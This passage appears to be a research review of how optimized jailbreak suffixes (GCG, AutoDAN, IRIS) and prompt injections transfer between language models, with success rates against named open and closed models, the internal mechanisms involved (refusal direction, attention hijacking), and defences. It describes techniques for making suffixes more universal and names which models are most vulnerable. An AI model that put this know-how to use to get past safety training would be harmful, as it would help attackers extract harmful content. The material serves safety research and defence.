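An attack on PaLM-2 counted as successful if any of eight replies was harmful. Its 36.1% could therefore reflect an average success rate per reply as low as 5.4%, if every request has the same chance of success (1 − (1 − 0.054)⁸ ≈ 0.36), or as high as 36.1%, if each request either always succeeds or never does. In the last row, PaLM-2 had up to 32 chances per request (four suffixes with eight replies each), compared with four for the GPT and Claude models.

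### Long optimization reduced transfer

Zou and colleagues also tracked transfer during the search on the four Vicuna and Guanaco models. The success rate on other models rose in the first half of the run, while the loss fell steeply, then began to decline in the second half as the loss levelled off. They read this as a sign of overfitting, with the later changes exploiting peculiarities of the source models.

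A similar pattern appears when suffixes made for one request are tested on others. In *AnchorRep* (2026), suffixes with a final loss of at least 1.5 succeeded on other requests 71.3% of the time, compared with 46.3% for those with a lower loss. This comparison does not isolate the effect of stopping early, because the searches that ended with a high loss may also have started from different kinds of requests. Still, both results suggest that a lower loss need not mean better transfer.

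### Thirteen open models

Transfer is hard to test on closed models. Meade and colleagues point out that a developer may have patched the model against known suffixes, and that outsiders don't know which filters and hidden instructions are used with it. They therefore focused on 13 open models. Six of these, from the Llama 2, Gemma and Starling families, had gone through preference training, in which a model learns from judgments about which of two replies is better.

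They used the same source models as in 2023: Vicuna-7B alone, two sizes of Vicuna, and two sizes each of Vicuna and Guanaco. For each of these three groups, they optimized three suffixes on 25 AdvBench requests chosen from a subset without near-duplicates, with a limit of 24 hours per search. They changed the scoring in two ways. To judge whether each reply was harmful, they used a classifier, Meta's Llama Guard, instead of searching for refusal phrases. They also reported the increase over the success rate without a suffix, averaged over the three suffixes, so that harmful requests a model already answered would not inflate the result.

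Transfer was inconsistent. Some suffixes transferred to Guanaco-7B and to another chat model, MPT-7B, but the mean increase was zero on three of the preference-trained models, Gemma-7B, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Starling-7B-β. Meade and colleagues counted any decrease as zero, so a mean of zero implies that no suffix increased the number of requests these models complied with. They also tested the suffixes on the same requests used in the search, which should have favoured the suffixes. But they used so few requests that they could easily have missed a transfer rate of a few per cent.

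Meade and colleagues ran new searches on the preference-trained models themselves, singly and in pairs, to check whether transfer had failed because the source models were too different from the targets. Suffixes did not transfer between Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-2-13B-Chat in either direction. In 2023, by contrast, Zou and colleagues found that suffixes made for Vicuna-7B nearly always worked on larger versions of Vicuna.

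On Llama-2-13B-Chat, the search found little that could transfer. Suffixes optimized directly on that model raised the attack success rate by only 4 points on average. Two of the three suffixes drew no harmful replies, so the third must have gained 12 points (three requests out of 25), three times the average.

### Learning to refuse without becoming robust

Meade and colleagues attributed much of the difference to how developers had trained the models. Instead of using preference training, developers can fine-tune a model on example replies. These sometimes come from another chat model, so the new model learns to imitate its refusals, as Vicuna and Koala did. The fine-tuned group also included models trained on a few hundred safety examples or on examples generated with the help of written guidelines.

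In the most informative case, Meade and colleagues fine-tuned the base version of Llama 2 on replies from Llama-2-7B-Chat. Without a suffix, the copy was about as safe as the original. Across five sets of harmful requests, it gave harmful replies to 0.2% on average, compared with 0% for the original. But GCG broke the copy within the first few rounds, while the original was much slower and harder to break. The copy had learned to refuse plain requests without acquiring the original's resistance to optimized ones, a difference that a test with plain requests would not have revealed.

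Preference training doesn't fully explain why suffixes work on some models and fail on others. Suffixes often failed on OpenChat-3.5, which had no preference training. Meade and colleagues reproduced the 2023 transfer to GPT-3.5, which did have it, though they saw little transfer to GPT-4. The amount and quality of safety data also differ between developers, and only the experiment with the Llama 2 copy partly controls for this.

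Meade and colleagues say explicitly that they do not claim that no suffix transfers to preference-trained models. Their claim is that GCG does not find one *reliably*, by which they mean in most runs, and that suffixes do not transfer *consistently*, by which they mean to most other models. (They later renamed the paper. These results and definitions come from the April 2024 version.)

### The best of fifty suffixes

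Huang and colleagues tested how well the best suffix from many runs would do, rather than the average one. On each of five open models, they made 50 GCG suffixes, one for each of 50 AdvBench requests. They then tried every suffix on all 50 requests and all five models, with a newer version of Llama Guard as the judge. For each pair of source and target models, they compared the success rate when each suffix is used only on its own request with the success rate of the single suffix that works on the most requests.

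The gap between the two is very large, as these examples show (in per cent):

| Source model | Target model | Each suffix on its own request | Best single suffix on all requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | Llama 2 | 34 | 88 |
| Llama 3 | Llama 3 | 2 | 18 |
| Llama 3 | Vicuna | 44 | 94 |
| Llama 3 | Mistral v0.2 | 12 | 84 |
| Mistral v0.1 | GPT-3.5 | 24 | 92 |
| Mistral v0.1 | GPT-4o | 0 | 6 |
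| Llama 3 | GPT-4o | 0 | 2 |

Fewer than one in ten suffixes worked this broadly. The search did not optimize for universality or transfer, since each run used only one request and one model.

The first row resembles the 2023 result on Llama 2, where a shared suffix beat suffixes made for single requests. Huang and colleagues offer three partial explanations. The search stops far from the best possible suffix, so repeated runs vary widely and the best of 50 is partly lucky. Some requests also produce better suffixes than others. Across ten random seeds, the difference between the five best and the five worst requests was statistically significant. Finally, the loss may be a poor guide to compliance. On average, a suffix worked better on the other requests than on the one it was made for.

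The figures above also overstate the success of the chosen suffix, because they use the same 50 requests to choose it and to score it. When Huang and colleagues tested on 50 new requests, a plain GCG suffix from Llama 3 succeeded against GPT-3.5 on 20% of them, compared with 50% in the earlier test.

### Where the 76% on GPT-4o comes from

Huang and colleagues' most widely quoted success rates, 76% on GPT-4o and 66% on OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini, come from their method IRIS, not from plain GCG. IRIS adds a term to the loss that favours suffixes which weaken the model's internal refusal signal. They combined it with two search programs, GCG and AutoDAN. AutoDAN starts from a jailbreak prompt that a person wrote, so its results are not meaningless strings found from scratch.

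All the attacks in the next table came from Llama 3, and the figures are success rates in per cent on 50 new requests:

| Target model | GCG | GCG with IRIS | AutoDAN | AutoDAN with IRIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 20 | 86 | 72 | 90 |
| GPT-4 | 0 | 30 | 14 | 52 |
| GPT-4o | 2 | 22 | 56 | 76 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2 | 22 | 60 | 86 |

On GPT-4o, switching from GCG to AutoDAN made a larger difference than including the added term did. The 76% result is therefore good evidence that prompts optimized on an 8-billion-parameter model can transfer to a much stronger one, but weaker evidence that meaningless suffixes can. The relevant figures for those suffixes are 22% with the added term and 2% without it.

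The same prompts were less effective on a different benchmark, HarmBench. AutoDAN with IRIS succeeded there on 56% of requests to GPT-4o and 26% of requests to GPT-4.

### How the three papers can all be right

Much of the apparent contradiction arises because the reported rates measure different things. Huang and colleagues' results on o1-mini, another OpenAI reasoning model, can be summarized in three ways. The 50 prompts, each tried on 50 requests, succeeded in 538 of 2,500 attempts, or 21.5%. The prompt they selected in advance as the best succeeded on 54% of the requests, and at least one of the 50 prompts worked on 88%. Meade and colleagues calculated their rate roughly like the first of these, while the last row of Zou and colleagues' table is closer to the third.

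Trying more suffixes helps only if some of them transfer. When all 50 plain GCG suffixes from Llama 3 were tried on GPT-3.5, at least one worked for 70% of requests, compared with 20% for the best suffix alone. On GPT-4o, the share stayed at 2%.

The choice of judge can raise or lower the measured success rate. Both later papers replaced refusal-phrase counts, which tend to overstate success, with the classifier Llama Guard. But Llama Guard misses some harmful replies, particularly fake news articles and replies in foreign languages, according to Huang and colleagues, who also scored their HarmBench attacks with a second classifier. Switching to the second classifier raised the best single prompt's success rate on GPT-4o from 44% to 56%, but lowered it on GPT-4 from 32% to 26%. On o1-mini, the rate at which at least one of 50 prompts succeeded fell from 86% to 71%. The operator's instructions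 also affect the success rate a great deal. In one comparison by Huang and colleagues, removing a safety message from the start of the conversation raised AutoDAN's rate from 0% to 32%.

The papers mostly agree when they test the same target model. Meade and colleagues found no transfer to Llama 2, and Huang and colleagues' best GCG suffixes from other models had a success rate of at most 4% on it. Both groups found GPT-3.5 easy to break, as Zou and colleagues had. A paper that tests mainly on GPT-3.5 will therefore report much more transfer than one that tests mainly on Llama 2, even if both use the same suffixes.

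GPT-4 is the exception. Zou and colleagues reported a success rate of 34.5% for the better of two suffixes from Vicuna. Huang and colleagues could choose from 50 suffixes made on a later version of Vicuna and still got 0%. Neither the number of attempts nor the choice of run can explain why the second result is lower. The judge may account for some of the difference, and OpenAI may have changed the model. Zou and colleagues had tested the March 2023 version and told OpenAI their results before publishing them. Outsiders cannot separate these explanations, which is why Meade and colleagues preferred open models.

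### Transfer to newer models

The most careful recent test concerns a related problem, prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in an email or web page, hoping that an AI agent will carry them out. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) used GCG to place meaningless tokens before and after such an instruction, with Qwen3-4B as the source model. A program checked whether the agent had performed the requested action, such as sending an email, so the result didn't depend on a judge's reading of the reply.

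They made one set of injections for single tasks and another to work across tasks, and tested transfer only with injections that had already worked on the source model. Success rates are in per cent:

| Target model | Made for one task | Made for many tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (source) | 61.3 | 47.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7 | 36.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4 | 29.6 |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning version | 21.7 | 22.3 |
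| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9 | 7.7 |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | under 2 | under 2 |

Injections made for many tasks lost less of their effectiveness in transfer than injections made for a single task, as one would expect if the single-task injections had adapted to details of their task. Even a Qwen model almost 60 times the size of the source model remained vulnerable. Transfer to models outside the Qwen family mostly failed, even though the injections had been selected because they worked on the source model.

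GPT-5 was still vulnerable to other kinds of search. Hofer and colleagues also used a program in which one language model writes readable injections and revises them based on the target's replies. The across-task version, run directly against GPT-5, succeeded in only 4.7% of attempts, but over four separate searches it succeeded at least once on 30% of the tasks. Access to the target's replies helped the attacker more than gradients from a different model did.

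Other papers from 2026 show that transfer still depends heavily on the target model. *TAO-Attack* (2026) optimized one suffix on Vicuna-7B and reached a success rate of 82% on GPT-3.5, but its rates on GPT-4 Turbo and two Gemini models were low. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) reports no successful transfer from Mistral-7B to Google's open Gemma models, including models as recent as Gemma-4-31B. Its suffixes had reached a very low loss on Mistral-7B, so overfitting may have contributed to the failure.

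*SlotGCG* (2026), however, reports that its tokens, also optimized on Vicuna-7B, transferred at rates comparable to or higher than those reported in 2023. Its closed targets were GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. *JailBound* (2026) optimized attacks on Qwen2.5-14B and reached an average success rate of 20.8% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model on which Hofer and colleagues measured less than 2%. Both figures can be correct because the two tests had different goals and used different kinds of prompts, so no single "transfer rate" describes that model.

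*Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) found that most of the GCG prompts that had worked on large models also worked on small ones. An attacker usually needs prompts to transfer from small models to large ones, because the models with public weights tend to be smaller.

Similarity between the source and target models may be a common factor in whether attacks transfer. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) found that, among 20 open models, success on one model was a better predictor of success on another when the two were more alike internally. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* looks for predictors of transfer in the model's activations, and *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) tries to explain transfer by the functions that different models share.

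A literature search in December 2026 found no published success rate for a meaningless suffix transferred to any closed model released that year. *SALSA* (2026), a suffix paper from November, used the older GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o as its closed targets. Developers may have run such tests privately, and researchers may have had little reason to publish failed attacks.

The nearest substitute is a test that used readable text. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) took 40 invented conversations that had drawn the most harmful class of reply from the open model GPT-OSS-120B and replayed them unchanged on other models. They drew clearly harmful replies from Gemini 3 Flash in 70% of cases, from Claude Opus 4.7 in 17.5% and from Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 15%. The rates for the most harmful class alone were 22.5%, 7.5% and 5%.

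## What universal suffixes do inside a model

Some GCG suffixes work on only a handful of requests, while others work on up to 60%. Anyone with a model's weights can investigate why by recording its internal calculations and comparing strong suffixes with weak ones. Two studies have done this on a large scale. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (Ball, Hasrati and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) measures how far each suffix moves a model's internal state away from refusal. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif, 2025) traces how a suffix affects that state.

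### The refusal direction

For each input token, a language model computes an activation, a long vector of numbers that each layer updates in turn. The activations that matter most here are those of the last few tokens before the reply, which mark the start of the assistant's turn. The model computes the first token of its reply from the last of these activations.

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues, whose method Ball and colleagues follow, showed how to find refusal in these vectors. They ran a model on harmful and harmless requests, recorded the activation at the same layer and token each time, and subtracted one average from the other. With n harmful and m harmless requests, the refusal direction is

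v = (1/n) Σᵢ aᵢ(harmful) − (1/m) Σⱼ aⱼ(harmless)

Arditi and colleagues found that removing this component from a model's activations suppresses its refusal of harmful requests, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones. The result held in 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. This is causal evidence because they changed the activations directly and observed the effect on behaviour.

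Ball and colleagues used v to define three measures. In these definitions, aᵢ is the activation on request i alone, aᵢⱼ is the activation on the same request with suffix j, and ⟨a, v⟩ is the dot product, the sum of the products of matching entries.

- **Refusal connectivity** is how strongly the request alone activates the refusal direction: sᵢ = ⟨aᵢ, v⟩.
- **Suffix push** is how much the suffix lowers that value: Δᵢⱼ = ⟨aᵢ, v⟩ − ⟨aᵢⱼ, v⟩.
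- **Orthogonal shift** is the length of the rest of the movement, at right angles to v: δᵢⱼ = ‖(aᵢⱼ − p(aᵢⱼ)) − (aᵢ − p(aᵢ))‖, where p(a) = (⟨a, v⟩/‖v‖²)v is the part of a that lies along v.

Here is an invented example with two-dimensional activations. Suppose harmful requests average (3, 2) and harmless ones (1, 2), so that v = (2, 0). A certain harmful request has the activation (4, 1), and two suffixes move it to different places:

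| Input | Activation | Dot product with v | Push | Orthogonal shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | (4, 1) | 8 | – | – |
| With suffix A | (1, 3) | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| With suffix B | (3, 6) | 6 | 2 | 5 |

Suffix B moves the activation further in total, but most of that movement is orthogonal. Suffix A lowers the dot product to 2, the same as for the average harmless request. In a real model, the orthogonal shift combines movement in a huge number of directions into one length, so it measures how much else changed but doesn't identify what changed.

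### What predicted success

Ball and colleagues studied four models: Qwen2.5-3B, Vicuna-13B, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-3.2-1B. For each model, they ran GCG with 100 different random seeds on each of 100 harmful requests, which produced 10,000 suffixes. They then tried every suffix on the 99 requests it was not made for, or 990,000 pairs per model. They used a language model to judge the replies, and a human checker agreed with its judgments on 98.65% of a sample of 2,000.

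They then fitted a logistic regression, which predicts the log-odds of success from the three measures together. The regression also accounted for some requests being easier to break and some suffixes being stronger overall. In the table, each coefficient is the change in log-odds when a measure rises by one standard deviation. The last column comes from a separate regression on how similar two requests are in meaning, measured from the model's activations.

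| Model | Push | Refusal connectivity | Orthogonal shift | Similarity of requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3.05 | −1.29 | 0.29 | 0.65 |
| Vicuna-13B | 3.45 | −4.85 | −0.78 | 0.06 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 3.61 | −1.38 | −0.28 | 0.62 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.06 | −0.18 | 0.53 | 0.27 |

A stronger push raised the odds of success on every model. For Qwen, the fitted equation gives a success probability of about 3% for a pair that is average in every respect, and about 39% if the push is one standard deviation stronger. For Llama 3.2, the same increase raises the probability only from 0.14% to 0.41%.

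Similarity between requests predicted little. It explained at most 4.8% of the variation, and less when a separate sentence-comparison model judged the similarity. A suffix made for one request is therefore not much more likely to work on a related request than on an unrelated one. (This may not hold for near-duplicates, which are probably scarce among 100 requests from ten categories of harm.)

Refusal connectivity is harder to interpret. In the joint regression, it lowers the odds of success on every model, though the effect on Llama 3.2 is not statistically significant. When Ball and colleagues tested it alone, it had a significant effect only on Vicuna. A possible reason is that success depends on ⟨aᵢⱼ, v⟩, the value along the refusal direction once the suffix is in place, which equals connectivity minus push. Higher connectivity would then lower the odds of success when push is held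 constant. Without that control, suffixes may also push requests with higher connectivity further, which would hide the effect.

For the same reason, the regression is limited evidence about causes. Ball and colleagues measured the activation just before the reply, when a model about to refuse should have a high value along v, whatever causes the refusal. A strong push may therefore be partly a sign that the attack has already worked.

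Ball and colleagues tested whether their measures could guide an attack by changing GCG's loss to reward push as well as an affirmative opening, then making new suffixes for 20 requests to Llama 3.2. Over 40,000 combinations, the success rate rose from 1.4% to 2.1% with the best of six settings, but fell to about 1% with two others. Rewarding orthogonal shift raised the rate from 1.5% to 2.7%, but over only 2,000 combinations (from 29 successes to 53). Some of each gain may be luck, since they picked the best setting after seeing the results. They also had Vicuna rephrase the requests, and found that phrasings with a lower value along v were slightly easier to jailbreak. The correlations were −0.08 on Qwen and −0.18 on Llama 3.2, so this value accounted for at most about 3% of the variation.

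Suffixes transferred better from Llama 3.2 to Qwen than from Qwen to Llama 3.2. Ball and colleagues describe Llama 3.2 as the more strongly aligned of the two, so a suffix that can break a harder model may also break an easier one. The asymmetry could also arise solely because Qwen is easier to attack, since suffixes worked most widely on Qwen and least widely on Llama 3.2 even when each model was attacked with its own suffixes. Separating the two explanations would require testing suffixes from several source models on the same target.

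### Blocking and restoring the attack

Push describes where the activation ends up, but not how the suffix moves it there. These models are transformers, in which only attention carries information from one token to another, so a suffix can affect the marker before the reply only through attention. At each layer, the model gives every earlier token a weight between 0 and 1, multiplies a vector computed from that token by the weight, and adds up the results. Several units called attention heads do this in parallel, and the model adds their total to the current token's activation.

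Ben-Tov and colleagues studied this route mainly in Gemma2-2B, a small chat model from Google. They ran GCG separately on 300 requests and kept 1,200 suffixes, including some from intermediate steps of the search. They then tested each suffix on 741 harmful requests and defined its universality as the share on which it worked. Although GCG had optimized each suffix for a single request, most worked on more than 2% of the 741, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%.

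They then took 1,000 successful attacks and blocked one later part of the text at a time from attending to the suffix. Nearly every attack failed when they blocked the marker before the reply, but attacks failed only occasionally when they blocked the words of the reply. This means the suffix has most of its effect before the model has written anything.

The suffixes GCG finds evidently affect more than the opening of the reply, although GCG's loss rewards only the opening. Ben-Tov and colleagues tested whether blocking the suffix's influence on the marker stops attacks only because the model then begins with a refusal and continues as it began. When they forced the reply to begin with "Sure" or with meaningless filler, the block still stopped nearly all the attacks. Even when they supplied a whole affirmative opening, it stopped more than 60% of attacks for most suffixes.

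In a second experiment, Ben-Tov and colleagues tested the opposite direction. They paired 300 failed attacks with successful attacks on the same requests. They then reran each failed prompt, replacing the attention output at the marker tokens with the values recorded from the successful attack. Most of the failures became successes, even though the prompt still contained the unsuccessful suffix. Also copying the values for the first few tokens of the reply increased the number of successes only slightly.

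The block shows that almost all of these attacks need the suffix's influence on the marker. The patch shows that the right values at the marker are usually enough, but not that the suffix's share of those values would be enough by itself, because the copied output also contains what attention brought in from the request.

### How much of the signal comes from the suffix

To measure that share, Ben-Tov and colleagues split the output of attention at the last marker token into the parts that come from different stretches of the prompt. Let y be the whole output at some layer and y_T the part that comes from a set of tokens T. The dominance score of T is

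D(T) = ⟨y_T, y⟩ / ‖y‖²

The scores of all the parts add up to 1. Suppose the suffix contributes (3, 1), the request (0, 1) and everything else (1, 0), so that y = (4, 2) and ‖y‖² = 20. The suffix then has a dominance score of (12 + 2)/20 = 0.7, the request 0.1 and the rest 0.2. A part that points against the total has a negative score, and the others can then add up to more than 1.

Ben-Tov and colleagues compared GCG suffixes with five other kinds of added text: random words, irrelevant facts, style instructions, forceful but harmless instructions, and a hand-written jailbreak. In the upper half of the layers, GCG suffixes had more than 1.5 times the dominance of any other kind. In successful attacks, the request contributed very little.

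More dominant suffixes also tended to be more universal. For 350 suffixes on Gemma2, the rank correlation between dominance and universality at layer 20 was 0.55 (95% confidence interval 0.47 to 0.62), where 1 would mean that both measures rank the suffixes in the same order. For 100 suffixes on Qwen2.5-1.5B, it was 0.62. The relationship was similar when Ben-Tov and colleagues looked only at attempts that ended in a refusal, so dominance is not simply a by-product of success. Ball and colleagues' regression has no comparable check on push.

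The correlation may still overstate the role of dominance. The 1,200 suffixes include intermediate steps from the same searches, and dominance rises as a search proceeds. If universality rises too, some of the correlation could reflect how far each search had progressed when Ben-Tov and colleagues took the suffix. Suffixes from the same search also aren't independent, which would make the confidence interval too narrow.

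They also changed the search to favour suffixes that attract more of the model's attention. On Gemma2, the average share of requests on which a suffix worked rose from 11.2% to 20.9%. On Llama-3.1-8B it rose from 2.1% to 9.5%, and on Qwen2.5 only from 35.1% to 38.6%. These gains are better evidence than the correlation is that attention helps make a suffix universal.

### A defence that weakens the strongest links

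If universal suffixes depend on unusually strong attention, weakening the strongest links should harm them more than it harms ordinary prompts. Ben-Tov and colleagues ranked all the attention weights from the user's message to the marker and reduced the top 1% to a tenth of their size while the model ran. The method requires no training and does not need to know which part of the message is a suffix. The table gives percentages before and after the change:

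| Model | Attack success | Knowledge test (MMLU) | Preferred answers (AlpacaEval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 60.0 → 9.3 | 56.7 → 55.7 | 65.6 → 63.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.0 → 16.3 | 57.5 → 56.9 | 35.2 → 34.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.0 → 23.7 | 67.3 → 66.7 | 54.3 → 52.7 |

Ben-Tov and colleagues built each test set from 60% successful attacks, 20% failures and 20% borderline cases, so the starting success rate of 60% doesn't measure how vulnerable the models were. The success rate then fell by more than half on every model. Scores dropped by about one point or less on the knowledge test and by one to two points on AlpacaEval, which compares a model's answers to ordinary requests with those of a reference model.

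All the suffixes in this test came from searches on undefended models. An attacker with the weights could search again with the defence on for a suffix that spreads its influence over many weaker links. The results therefore show how well the defence stops existing suffixes, but not how much harder it would make finding new ones.

### Whether the two accounts describe one process

The effects in both studies occur at the last tokens before the reply, and one explanation could connect them. The suffix would take up most of the attention at the marker, so less information about the harmful request would reach it. The activation would then not reach a high value along the refusal direction, and the model would comply. Ben-Tov and colleagues suggest this explanation because they found that the request contributes less in successful attacks.

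A suffix could still score high on one measure and low on the other, because dominance measures how much of the signal comes from the suffix and push measures where the signal points. In the example above, the suffix would supply 70% of the attention output whether that output pointed towards refusal or away from it. Ben-Tov and colleagues leave open the link with earlier work on directions, and neither study computed both measures for the same suffixes.

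*JailbreakScope*, by He, Wang and colleagues, comes closer to a joint test. Across seven kinds of attack and five models, they found a strong correlation between shifts in the model's representation of harm and changes in the attention heads and other components that promote refusal or compliance. But they scored each component using words chosen with the directions that separate harmful from safe inputs, so some correlation would be likely even if the two changes had separate causes.

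Other results do not fit the simple chain. In *JailbreakLens* (2024), GCG prompts raised the activity of an attention head linked with affirmation in Llama-2-7B from about 0 to 0.98, but did not lower the activity of a head linked with refusal. Yet Ball and colleagues found their largest push coefficient on a Llama 2 model of the same size. Both results can hold if the suffix mainly adds a competing signal, because a strong compliance signal can lower the total along v while the refusal-promoting part stays active. Dominance may also be specific to strings that follow the request. In *Beyond Suffixes* (2026), Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan found that when an optimized string came before the request, attention at most layers stayed mainly on the request, even in successful attacks.

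### More than one direction

Ball and colleagues measure everything against a single refusal direction, but later work suggests that refusal involves more than one. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found regions of directions that control refusal, with up to five dimensions, in every model it tested. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed separate directions for 11 sets of requests, including requests for harmful content, requests too vague to answer and requests beyond the model's abilities. The directions typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 with each other, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

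However, adding any of the 11 directions had nearly the same effect. The model refused both harmful and harmless requests more often, and the choice of direction mainly affected how it worded the refusal. This gives some support to Ball and colleagues' use of one direction to predict whether a model refuses. But some of what they count as orthogonal shift could be movement along other directions that also control refusal, which might help explain why the coefficient for orthogonal shift is positive on two models and negative on the other two.

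A more serious ambiguity is that harmful requests differ from harmless ones both in being harmful and in being refused. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports that models represent these two properties along different directions. Steering along the harmfulness direction can make a model treat a harmless instruction as harmful, whereas steering along the refusal direction tends to produce a refusal without changing whether the model internally classifies the instruction as harmful. The paper also reports that some jailbreaks reduce the refusal signal but leave the harmfulness signal largely intact.

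A push away from v could mean that the model now represents the request as harmless, or that it still represents the request as harmful but no longer refuses. A monitor that reads the harmfulness signal could catch the attack only in the second case. *HARC* (2026) found both patterns among attacks written in ordinary language or code. One hand-written jailbreak suppressed the refusal signal but not the harmfulness signal, an automated attack lowered the harmfulness signal while the refusal signal remained active, and an attack disguised as a programming task suppressed both. It is not clear which pattern GCG suffixes follow.

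### Reversing the shift

If a suffix works by moving activations in a particular direction, pushing them back should stop the suffix from working. Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Stories to Features*, using directions for 1,036 pairs of opposed concepts, such as honesty and deception. They had language models write roughly two million short stories in matched pairs, with one story for each side of a concept pair, and computed each direction as the difference between the two sides' average activations.

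They used a faster variant of GCG to make suffixes and compared the activations at the last token before the reply with and without them. The suffixes moved the activations towards concepts such as harmful-content generation and secret disclosure. Scherbakov and colleagues then steered the models against the directions that had shifted, and as a control steered them along random directions of matched strength. The table gives average harmfulness scores on a scale from 0 to 1:

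| Model | No steering | Random directions | Against the shifted directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.527 | 0.377 | 0.079 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.340 | 0.332 | 0.201 |

Steering against the chosen directions reduced harm much more than random steering did on both models. On Qwen3, random steering still achieved about a third of the reduction, so this model's compliance was partly easy to disrupt with any steering. Steering did not increase refusals of harmless requests, which stayed between 0% and 0.6%.

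The names of the concepts are less certain than the effect of the steering. Scherbakov and colleagues warn that a large reading on one direction can come from another direction correlated with it. On Qwen3, one of the three largest shifts was towards fulfilling requests written in cipher, which may reflect what the suffixes look like more than why they work.

### From small models to frontier models

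The suffix experiments in these studies used open models with 1 to 13 billion parameters. Arditi and colleagues found refusal directions in models with up to 72 billion parameters, so the evidence for those directions is broader than the evidence for the findings about push and attention. Outsiders cannot repeat these measurements on a closed model.

Even among small models, the results were weaker where attacks succeeded less often. Ball and colleagues' measures explained between 50% and 69% of the variation in success on three models, but only 19% on Llama 3.2, where suffixes transferred least. Successes there were so rare that they gave the regression little data, a problem that would arise on any well-defended model. With Ben-Tov and colleagues' defence in place, attacks still succeeded most often on Llama-3.1-8B, the largest of their three models, but a comparison of three models from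 three developers cannot show that size was the reason.

Current frontier models also often write long reasoning before they answer. The decision to comply may then depend on thousands of tokens after the opening marker, and attention can carry information from the suffix and the request to each of them. Blocking a single route might therefore stop fewer attacks. The reasoning might also restore the harmful request's influence after the suffix had suppressed it at the marker. A developer could check by repeating the blocking experiment before the reasoning begins and again just before the final answer.

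## Why attacks on text transfer and attacks on internal vectors do not

Two models can give similar answers while representing the same text with very different internal vectors. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (October 2025), Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues use this fact to explain why text suffixes sometimes transfer between language models, while optimized images had failed to transfer between vision-language models, which accept both images and text. They propose that an attack can transfer if it changes the input, which every model receives in the same form. An attack that changes a model's internal vectors should not transfer unless the two models' vectors happen to be aligned.

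### Images that broke only the model they were made for

In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) tested more than 40 open models. They adjusted the pixels of an image until a model complied with many harmful requests. This always worked on the attacked model, but the same image had almost no effect on other models, even those built on the same language model. An image optimized against eight models at once jailbroke all eight but no model outside the group.

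The images transferred only partially, and only between closely related models. When two models had started from identical weights and one had seen some additional training data, an image made for one raised the other's harmfulness score from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the source model. But an image made for a model after one pass through its training data had little effect on the same model after three passes.

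In these models, an image encoder turns the picture into vectors, and a small network called a projector converts them into the kind of vectors the language model uses for tokens. Text instead arrives as tokens, and each language model looks up its own vector for each one. Gupta and colleagues therefore treat text as the real input of a vision-language model and an image as a disturbance of the model's internal vectors.

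### Two networks that compute the same function

Let φ(x) be the internal vector, with H entries, that a network computes from an input x, and let its output be f(x) = w · φ(x), where w is a fixed vector of weights. A second network uses the internal vector Q⁻¹φ(x) and the weights Qᵀw, where Q is any invertible matrix. Its output is

(Qᵀw) · (Q⁻¹φ(x)) = wᵀQQ⁻¹φ(x) = w · φ(x)

so the two networks agree on every input. If an attacker changes the input from x to x + δ, both outputs become w · φ(x + δ), and the attack does the same harm to both.

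Suppose the attacker instead adds the same vector d to each network's internal vector. The first network's output changes by w · d and the second's by (Qᵀw) · d = wᵀQd. These changes might happen to be equal for a particular d, but they are equal for every d only if wᵀQ = wᵀ.

A rotation in two dimensions shows the difference. Take w = (1, 0), an input with φ(x) = (2, 1), and a Q that rotates vectors by about 53°:

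Q = [0.6 −0.8; 0.8 0.6]

The second network then has the internal vector (2, −1) and the weights (0.6, −0.8), and both networks output 2. Adding d = (3, 0) inside the first network raises its output from 2 to 5. Adding the same d inside the second gives the vector (5, −1) and an output of 3.8, so only 1.8 of the 3 points carry over. That fraction, 0.6, is the cosine of the rotation angle. With a rotation of 90°, adding d would not change the second network's output, and with 180° it would lower the output by 3.

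The vector d fails on the second network only because it is written in the first network's coordinates. The second network is no more robust than the first, since adding Q⁻¹d to its internal vector would raise its output by the full 3 points.

Much less carries over in high dimensions. The most damaging d of a given length points along w, so the share of harm that carries over, R, is the cosine of the angle between w and Qw. If Q is a random rotation, Qw is equally likely to point in any direction. The squared coordinates of a unit vector add up to 1, so each averages 1/H, and R has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√H. Its average size, ignoring the sign, is about

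√(2/(πH))

For H = 4,096, the vector length in several of the models Gupta and colleagues tested, this is 0.012. So the effect on the second network is on average about 1.2% as large as on the first, and half the time it goes in the opposite direction. The probability that |R| reaches 0.1 is below 3 in a billion.

Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real networks differ by more than a rotation. The derivation also assumes that the networks agree on every input, which is why input attacks transfer between them. Pixels are an input too, so two vision-language models that computed the same function of text and image would fail on the same images. Explaining why image attacks don't transfer therefore requires a further claim about real models, that separately trained projectors turn the same strange image into unrelated vectors.

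### Classifiers, internal prefixes and text suffixes

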